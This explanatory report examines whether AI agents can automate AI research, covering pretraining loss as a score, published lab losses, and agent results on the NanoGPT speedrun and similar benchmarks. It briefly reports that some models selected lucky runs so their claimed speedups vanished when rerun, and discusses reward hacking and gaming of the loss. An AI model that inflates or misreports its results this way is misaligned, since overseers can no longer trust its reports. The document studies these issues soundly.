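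The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with the compute used. The part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of compute, C^−a for the LSTM and C^−b for the transformer. If b is larger than a, the gain grows as C^(1−a/b). Gundlach and colleagues measured b as 0.093. Together with the first two rows of the table, that value implies that moving from the lower level of performance to the higher one took a transformer about 27 times as much compute and an LSTM about 100 times as much. This makes a about 0.067, so the gain is proportional to roughly C^0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

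The last two rows come from extrapolating these curves far beyond the experiments. The compute for 2023 is about a million times the level at which the fits begin, and the figure of 352 is for an early form of the transformer. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. As a precedent, Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers long believed a simple training method, SGD, was inherently worse for transformers than the newer Adam, until careful tuning nearly closed the gap. The exact multipliers could therefore be far off. The finding that the gain grows with scale is more secure, because it shows up within the measured range and other researchers found the same pattern in speech recognition.

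A searcher in 2015 would have had enough compute to notice the transformer's advantage. A single K40 GPU could have performed 10¹⁵ operations in about five minutes, and at that scale a transformer already needed only about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did. Part of that gain comes from refinements made after 2017, so the original transformer's lead would have been smaller, but probably still noticeable. Small tests could not have shown that the transformer's compute savings would grow to hundreds of times at larger scales while those from other ideas stayed below two times.

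The original results include a small example of how the size of a test can mislead. The base transformer scored only 38.1 on English-to-French translation, below every earlier system in the comparison with a French score, but the big version beat them all. Someone who had tried only the base version on French could have dropped the idea because of its score, without noticing that it used about a thirty-sixth of the compute of the best earlier single model.

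### What small tests miss

An AI searching for better training methods would start with small experiments, because it can run thousands of them. This works well for many improvements. Gundlach and colleagues removed most of the refinements that researchers had made to the transformer since 2017, including newer activation functions and ways of encoding position, and found that the slope of the scaling curve hardly changed. If such a refinement saves a third of the compute in a small model, it should save about a third in a large one.

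But these refinements accounted for little of the progress. Most of them gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual gains at small scale, including the gain from switching from LSTM to transformer, predicts a total factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. An agent that found twenty small improvements separately could therefore not assume their gains would multiply.

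By 2023, the switch to the transformer alone made up 72%, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Small tests are thus most reliable for the kind of change that has contributed least to these gains. These figures leave out most improvements in data, but Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, found that since 2019 better data has contributed more to pretraining than better architectures. If that continues, an automated researcher might make most of its progress by improving data, and rarely need to invent an architecture as important as the transformer.

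Two imaginary methods illustrate the difficulty for architecture search. Method A has a gain of 2 at every scale. Method B makes a small model slightly worse, with a gain of 0.8 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but its gain grows with compute as fast as the transformer's.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain of method A | Gain of method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 2.9 |
| 10²² | 2 | 38 |

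A search that tested everything at 10¹⁶ FLOP would keep A and discard B. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such methods exist but give no example of one that makes small models worse. They conclude that limits on compute can prevent researchers from discovering improvements as well as from using them.

The obvious remedy is to test each idea at several sizes and compare the slopes. In the example, tests at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP would reveal B's advantage. Together they would use 111 times as much compute as the smallest test alone, so the same compute budget would cover fewer than a hundredth as many ideas. An agent could save compute by running larger tests only on the ideas that did best at small scale, but that rule would eliminate B. The agent would need some other reason to expect B to improve, such as the observation that removing recurrence lets information pass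 directly between distant words, and that kind of judgement is hard to replace with persistence.

Slopes can also be misleading. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used a large set of training runs to work out how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Their formula recommended too little text. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models, a parameter count that left some out, and a training setting that Kaplan's team had kept constant. Following the formula wasted almost no compute within the range the team had tested. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023, a developer who still followed it would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who used the corrected Chinchilla formula of 2022.

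A laboratory running an automated search could also mistake its growing compute for progress. Mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parts for each word, need about half the compute of ordinary transformers, and this twofold gain stays roughly constant over time. Their gain over an LSTM, however, rises by about 63% a year, because developers keep training larger models and the LSTM falls further behind as models grow. A laboratory that scored its agents against an old baseline could therefore record steady improvement even if the agents had found nothing new.

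## Pretraining loss: a score for AI research

To show that one training method needs less compute than another, researchers have to pick a level of performance for both to reach. In pretraining, they usually pick a loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Patel relies on this score more than any other when he argues that AI research, like mathematics, has results that people can check.

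### Calculating the loss

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list for OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token on the list. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of −ln p over a whole test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

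L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

With invented probabilities, the calculation for Raschka's sentence looks like this:

| Next token | p | −ln p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average is 2.53. Most of it comes from "chocolate", which the model thought very unlikely.

Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 12.6. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among 12.6 equally likely tokens. A loss of 3.28, the target in the NanoGPT speedrun, is a perplexity of about 26.6. A model that had learned nothing and gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, because a writer could usually have continued in more than one way. The constant E in the Chinchilla formula is an estimate of the lowest achievable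 loss.

The loss also measures how far a model can compress text, since a program can use the model's predictions to store likely tokens in short codes and unlikely ones in longer codes. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the average code length in bits. At a loss of 3.28, a token takes 4.7 bits on average, compared with 15.6 for a model that has learned nothing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks compression is the core of modern AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he describes pretraining as building a compressor, and most other methods as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

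### Why Patel trusts it

In his reply to objections, Patel calls the loss on held-out text "extremely verifiable". Nobody has to write an answer key, because the text already contains the next token. Nobody has to judge the answers either, and anyone who runs the same model on the same text will get the same number.

The loss is more useful than a proof checker in one respect, because it registers small improvements. A proof either passes or fails, and a failed attempt may give little idea of how close it came. A change to a training method that lowers the loss from 3.30 to 3.29 is progress that further changes can build on. Patel adds that the loss measures progress in pretraining directly, since pretraining consists of adjusting a model's parameters to lower it. The loss must be measured on text the model has never seen, because a model that had memorised the text would score almost perfectly.

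Patel suggests three other scores that would still work if future AIs were not trained to predict text:

- how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen
- how fast an AI that has read only texts from before 1700 works out general relativity
- how many open mathematical problems an AI can solve

The second is a striking test but a poor guide for everyday research. Texts from before 1700 include Newton's *Principia* but not the geometry of curved space, and Einstein needed both. Almost every training method would fail completely, so the results would not show which of two methods was better. Each attempt would also require a new model trained only on old texts, and few such texts survive by modern standards. Counting solved problems gives finer results, but OpenAI's models now do very well on that measure and still can't edit Patel's videos. The loss is the only one of the four measures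 that researchers could routinely use today to compare two slightly different training methods.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

Nine days after Patel's essay, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models (models that have been through pretraining only) since GPT-3.5. He wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits, defined partly by loss, and not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. He considered this urgent enough to publish the losses even though they would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

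The rounded figures below for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), and the others from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

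These losses are far below 3.28 partly because the test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase, and code is more predictable than prose.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. According to 虎嗅网, solutions suddenly began appearing one after another in the company's Slack threads when the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki suggests that AI research could go the same way. As worded in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He also expects new abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

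Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the same comparison as Patel, and he has seen the internal results. The mathematics avalanche is only one case, though. It shows that an ability can arrive suddenly while the loss falls steadily, but it doesn't show at what loss AIs will start to invent good training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

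### Seven times faster

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. If the new rate continued from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 in about April 2027.

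A steeper curve is surprising because the Chinchilla formula predicts that the curve will flatten. Each twelvefold increase in text halves the data term, so each increase lowers the loss half as much as the previous one. For the decline to speed up, OpenAI must have increased its resources much faster than before or found considerably better methods, unless the measurement is misleading.

The exact figure is doubtful for several reasons. The data cover only 13 models, and METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

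Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose −ln p adds up to 225 over a page of code. The loss per token is 0.90 if a tokenizer cuts the page into 250 tokens, but 1.00 if it cuts the page into 225 longer ones, even though the model predicts the page equally well. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many entries, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. Without a correction, the switch would make progress before 2026 look smaller than it was and exaggerate the later acceleration. It could not explain the fall in loss during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

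The choice of test text is another problem. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it gets no better at anything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the unglamorous decisions that may still bring gains. And if AI models wrote some of the test code, newer models might predict it well partly because it resembles their own output.

Anthropic's figures help because they come from a different company and test set. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, shows Anthropic's losses falling from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. An internal model reached 0.225 in November 2026, a decline of about 0.04 a year since April. The rate roughly doubled, though the increase would be smaller counting only released models. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's decline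 also seems to have sped up in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI's losses had been unusually flat before then. Pretraining progress has probably accelerated at both companies, but OpenAI's factor of seven may be due as much to its slow earlier years as to its fast recent one.

### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Yet the models improved enormously over that period, mostly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. 机器之心 gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

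| Model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but o3 scores 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Scores also rose without a change in loss at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, all with a loss of 0.279.

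The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a matching acceleration. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have owed more to this skill at some times and to a better base model at others. The capability indices reflect both, but the loss reflects only the base model.

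The loss is still useful. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Among Anthropic's recent models, a lower loss has mostly gone with a higher capability score. From Fable 5, released in June 2026, to the November internal model, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. One exception is an internal model from August, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score. The laboratories were also improving their later training during this time, so the lower loss can't explain all of the rise in scores.

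A research agent would also put pressure on the score in a way that these historical comparisons don't capture. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a company that trains a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give some tokens in the test text a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its loss would be infinite. In Kaplan's subtler examples, as 机器之心 summarises them, developers could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls at the end of training, or let the training data drift from the format of the test data. Such changes can raise the loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning.

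Larsen et al. and Kaplan consider companies that want their loss to look high so that they can stay under a legal or voluntary limit. An agent doing research would want its loss to look low, but the same loose connection would still cause problems. If some adjustments raise the loss without doing lasting harm, reversing them would lower it without doing lasting good. An agent that tried thousands of changes and kept whatever lowered the loss would keep some of these along with the real improvements. The laboratory could filter them out by putting the best candidates through reinforcement learning and testing them again, but each check would then be slower and more expensive than reading off a loss.

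### Cindy Wu's objection

Cindy Wu, replying to Patel's essay on X, argued that he had hidden the hard part. Before anyone can improve a score, someone has to define one that avoids both Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Wu considers turning vague goals into formal ones that a model can pursue without cheating "most of the game of making AGI". This requires data and training environments, and she thinks Patel avoids the problem by saying that AI will automate the data.

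In his first reply, Patel says good scores already exist and lists the loss and the three others. He adds that a real breakthrough will show up on many of them, as the transformer did in tasks its inventors had not been working on. This suggests that a laboratory could guard against gaming by requiring improvements in the loss, in mathematics and in unfamiliar games at once, since a trick that exploits one score will probably fail on the others.

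But real improvements don't always show up in every score. The step from GPT-4o to o3 was one of the largest in the table above, yet the loss barely changed. A laboratory that required improvement on every score would have rejected that step. Someone therefore still has to decide which scores matter for which kind of change, though this is a smaller job than the one Wu describes.

Patel's second reply is about the data, which he thinks machine-learning researchers can improve without outside experts. As evidence, he cites an experiment he ran with Jerry Han, for which they spent tens of thousands of dollars on GPUs, perhaps as much as $100,000.

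### What Patel and Han measured

In the study, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han asked how much of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2025 came from better data and how much from better model recipes. A model recipe is everything about how a model is built and trained except its data. For each of the seven years, they chose one public recipe and one public data set.

The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The 2019 data set, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Newer data sets, such as UltraFineWeb, the 2025 data set, come from scrapes of the whole internet that are filtered much more cleverly. One method is to train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

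Patel and Han trained small models from scratch on combinations of recipes and data sets, at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They calculated compute by the usual rule, C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on about 5.7 billion tokens. For each combination, they tried several ways of dividing the compute between model size and training tokens and kept the best. They used the same tokenizer for all the models and repeated the runs behind each scaling curve at least three times with different random starting points.

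They then worked out compute-efficiency gains, with these results at the largest budget:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both, if the two gains multiplied | 44 | 1.88 |
| Both, as measured | about 15 | 1.57 |

Data improvements therefore gave more than three times the gain of recipe improvements. The last two rows differ because Patel and Han measured the combined figure directly, by comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, instead of multiplying the two separate gains. They found a gain of 1.57 times a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. Over six years that compounds to between 11 and 20 times, so the measured noise is too small to explain the shortfall from 44.

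The combined gain of 15 is also odd because it is barely more than the gain from data alone. Patel and Han describe improvements in recipes and data as mostly independent. They trained all 49 pairs of recipe and data set at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each data set explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But gains that add up in test scores at one compute budget may not multiply when converted into compute. With better data, a model reaches the 2019 score using a twelfth of the compute, and the newer recipes may help less at that smaller scale. The experiments on the transformer showed the same kind of shortfall.

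Runs this small probably understate the value of newer recipes. Patel and Han think these recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing instabilities that are rare in small models. Better filtering may matter less at large scale, because a big model has room to learn from mediocre text as well. The ranking of data above recipes could therefore change in a frontier model, and the study can't show whether it would. Anson Ho and colleagues earlier estimated total progress in pretraining software at about threefold a year, though with an error range from 1.5 to 64.

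### What the experiment means for Wu's objection

Part of the study supports Patel. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could find by experiment. They could filter the text differently, train a model on the result and see how it performs, none of which requires knowledge of law or medicine.

But the study doesn't support everything Patel draws from it. In his reply he credits synthetic text as well as filtering, but he and Han say they did not investigate synthetic data. They also left out text written by experts. Most of their data sets are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and they point out that selecting from a fixed stock of text can only improve it so much. So the experiment shows that filtering worked well up to 2025, but not whether AIs could keep improving the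 data once the best pages have been found.

A bigger problem for Patel's first reply is that he and Han could not use the loss to compare data sets. A model does best on text that resembles its training text, so the loss on any fixed test set would favour whichever data set resembled it most. They used the loss only to find the best model size within each data set. For the main comparison they used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. So the loss was least useful for measuring improvements in data, which were the larger source of progress.

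OLMES had its own bias. The Pile, a data set with scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse on it than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han don't find this surprising, because OLMES consists of questions in ordinary English prose, and a model learns little about those from patents or code. An agent with OLMES as its target would have thrown out the code, which would have been a mistake for a laboratory that wanted a coding assistant. The two scores also disagreed about the NeoX recipe, which scored below GPT-2's on OLMES at the largest budget but had a better loss on one of the newer data sets. Patel and Han could recognise these oddities because they knew what the benchmarks contained and what the data sets were for, and this is the kind of judgement Wu had in mind.

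### Tasks without an answer key

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. If they are right about the chasm, an AI could become very good at lowering a loss but remain poor at deciding whether it is still worth lowering.

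METR has tested something close to this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. In earlier tests, METR had found that the length of tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, was doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests included longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

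The first of these tasks is almost exactly the work that Wu says Patel leaves out. Kapoor was not surprised by the results, though he said understanding them would take much more research. The results concern public models in the autumn of 2026, and models' abilities in mathematics went from poor to excellent within about two years. But in mathematics, models could practise with automatic checks on their work. To learn to design evaluations in the same way, a model would need each of hundreds or thousands of attempts to be judged, and for now METR's staff do the judging.

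## The NanoGPT speedrun: AI agents on a small research problem

One part of AI research has a clear measure of success. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in May 2024, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. Anyone can check an entry, and a failed attempt costs very little. If AI agents can do AI research the way they do mathematics, they should succeed here first.

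### The rules and the price of an attempt

The rules on *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's page, require an entry to reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The target matches Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Contestants may change the architecture, settings, code and optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). A second track starts from a model with 350 million parameters and has a loss target of 2.92. On the optimizer track, contestants may change little except the optimizer and its settings, and they compete to use the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

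Checking an entry takes some statistics, because the same code gives a slightly different loss on every run and a slightly different time on every machine. Contestants run the old record and their own version several times on the same machine. The maintainer verifies the difference and subtracts it from the official time. In an example from METR (2026), the official record was 86.10 seconds, but on a contestant's machine the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22. The difference was 0.52 seconds, so the new record became 85.58 seconds.

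A run of 86 seconds on eight GPUs uses 0.19 GPU-hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rental price of $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, so a run costs about 50 cents and a check with eight runs costs $4 or $5. Compiling the code adds a little. Two prolific contestants told METR that they had each used only $3,000 to $4,000 worth of GPU time on all their records combined. One said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute".

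### Where the speedup came from

In April 2026 METR published a study of the contest's history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. With help from Claude Code, METR classified each record by where its main idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
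| Imported directly from a paper or library | The FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | Skip connections in a pattern from image networks | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the contest | The Muon optimizer | 1.6 times |

The three factors multiply to about 32, close to the total. Borrowed ideas, with or without changes, therefore account for a factor of about 20. This is good evidence for Patel's premise that AI research rewards people who connect known ideas.

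METR also graded how non-obvious each idea was. Shallow ideas include tuning a setting or switching to a new library, and moderate ones take some expertise to adapt. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a 21-fold speedup, while the novel ideas that METR called deep or breakthroughs contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. The grades are subjective, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if METR had misjudged many of the records.

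However, easy imports seem to have become scarce. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of those set after January 2025. In its later study, METR used an AI judge to estimate the work behind each record. Imported ideas took about two hours of work per 1% speedup, and inventions took roughly eight times as long. Agents that are good at recombining published ideas would have done very well in 2024 but would find the task harder now.

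The pace of improvement has varied. The record fell from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025, while contestants were catching up with published research, and took another 14 months to halve. During those 14 months, it stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR found that the average gain per record had held steady. It also cites two estimates that compute efficiency has improved by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year since the original GPT-2.

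Nearly all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations. Running the operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1, according to rough estimates of the operations in each record, perhaps because the 2024 code was already well optimised. So most of the progress is the kind a laboratory wants from its researchers, at least if it carries over to larger models.

### Four changes to a small model

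Muon, introduced in the third record, is the contest's best-known invention. A layer's parameters form a table of numbers, and so does each change the optimizer makes to them. Such a change usually acts strongly in a few directions and weakly in most others. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, so that the model also learns in the weak directions. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon applies a polynomial several times instead. The version in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a test of AI agents on the optimizer track, is:

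p(x) = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

A direction with strength 0.1 rises to 0.20, then 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00. One with strength 0.5 rises to 0.83 and then 1.00. The method only multiplies and adds tables of numbers, which GPUs do quickly. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both very large models, later adopted Muon.

A contestant set record 12 simply by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention, which made training 30% faster. Record 18 came from tuning, including lowering a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15.

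A record from May 2026 falls in between, and its history shows how much work a small gain can take. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account by one of three Yale students who set it for a class, begins with an inefficiency in attention. The vector y that attention computes for a word partly repeats the word's own value vector v, although the network already passes that information along by another route. A published method subtracts the repeated part. When the students tried it on three layers, the loss came out at 3.2816, just above the target. They then let each attention calculation learn how much to subtract:

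y ← y − tanh(α)(y·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and tanh keeps the strength of the correction between −1 and 1. The learned number α starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the old one. Adding 36 such numbers across six layers lowered the loss enough for the students to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps. The loss averaged 3.2787 over ten runs. Dropping the same steps without the new correction gave 3.2832, which is too high to pass.

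The record went from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. The students had tried about two dozen other ideas, including several published optimizers, and most made the result worse. They concluded that replacing a part is much harder than adding one, because contestants had tuned the existing parts for months.

### Four records with AI help

By April 2026 the official history credited AI agents with a share in four records. All four agents were systems that teams had built specially for machine-learning research:

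| Record | Agent | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | Hiverge | Faster distributed training and adjustable skip connections |
| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one program |
| 69 | Aster | Better use of the GPU's memory |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate and short texts early in training |

Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated the four contributions shallow or moderate and counted none as an invention. But recent human records looked much the same, so these four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

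METR names four limits on what we can learn from the contest. First, models may have seen the relevant ideas in training, either in the contest's own code or in papers. Second, the history contains only successes. Each AI record has a human co-author, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, what they cost or how closely people directed them. Third, what helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help one with more than 100 billion. Fourth, pretraining is only one part of AI research, and it is unclear how faster progress there would affect the rest.

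### What agents achieve on a budget

Counting agents' failures as well as their successes requires running the agents. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) did this and found that leading reasoning models could not match the human speedups, even when given detailed descriptions of the code changes. By March 2026, agents could at least run many experiments quickly. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's ran 700 in two days.

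In July METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for their own running costs and GPU time. The models started from record 78 and had up to five days. For comparison, METR estimated from interviews with contestants that a person needs about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would buy a speedup of about 4%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the code again, so the models had only been selecting lucky runs. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

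METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but it depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people could achieve a 1% speedup for only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120. The agents could also have spent less, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

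Other groups have had better results, partly because they used different tracks and starting points:

| Test in 2026 | Best result by agents | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prime Intellect, May, optimizer track | 2,930 steps | Human record of 2,990 |
| Recursive, June, timed track | 77.5 seconds | Previous record of 79.7 |
| METR, July, timed track | About 1.5% faster | About 4% from people for the same money |
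| Prime Intellect, August, optimizer track | 2,726 steps | Human record of 2,600 |

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 hours of GPU time. The agents had access to everything contestants were publishing and built their records largely from those ideas. When the company required them to propose something new, they failed to improve on the baseline. They were not fully autonomous, since staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on them but sometimes to restart an agent or enforce the rules. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that runs many lines of research in parallel and combines the promising ones.

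Prime Intellect's August test is the most informative of these because it covered 18 models and 153 runs and cut the agents off from the internet. The agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps. In just under nine days, Anthropic's Fable 5 reduced that to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. That result would also have beaten the human record from three months earlier, although Fable 5 may have learned some of the methods in training. Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

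According to Prime Intellect, almost every model found the same winning ideas, but they differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run, or blamed it for a failure caused by a bug in their own code. Stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results and retried rejected ideas after changing something else. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect can't tell whether the contest or the models are the reason.

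These results fit Patel's description of AI in mathematics well, with its persistence, wide knowledge and recombination. One group has used the same tool in both fields. *Automatic research from mathematics to AI research* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that improved a 32-year-old bound on a Ramsey number (a quantity in combinatorics) and was then moved to the optimizer track.

### Other research tasks with a score

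PostTrainBench tests a later stage of development, in which developers turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Rank and colleagues give an agent a small pretrained model, ten hours on a single H100 and one benchmark on which to improve the model's score. In March 2026 the best agent, Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had released. The original models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agent's gain may have come from teaching them to format their answers.

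By November the gap was much smaller on at least one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling software functions | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Writing short programs | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 36.5 | 44.8 |

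The agent beats the official version only at calling software functions, and it falls furthest behind on creative writing, which another AI model has to judge. The agents have one advantage in this comparison, because they train a separate model for each benchmark while the official version has to be good at everything. The official teams have an advantage too, because they use thousands of GPU-hours.

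Agents have beaten people on a problem from safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only the unreliable labels of a weaker one. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Opus 4.6 closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, several times as long as two people can work in a week, and they could also submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times.

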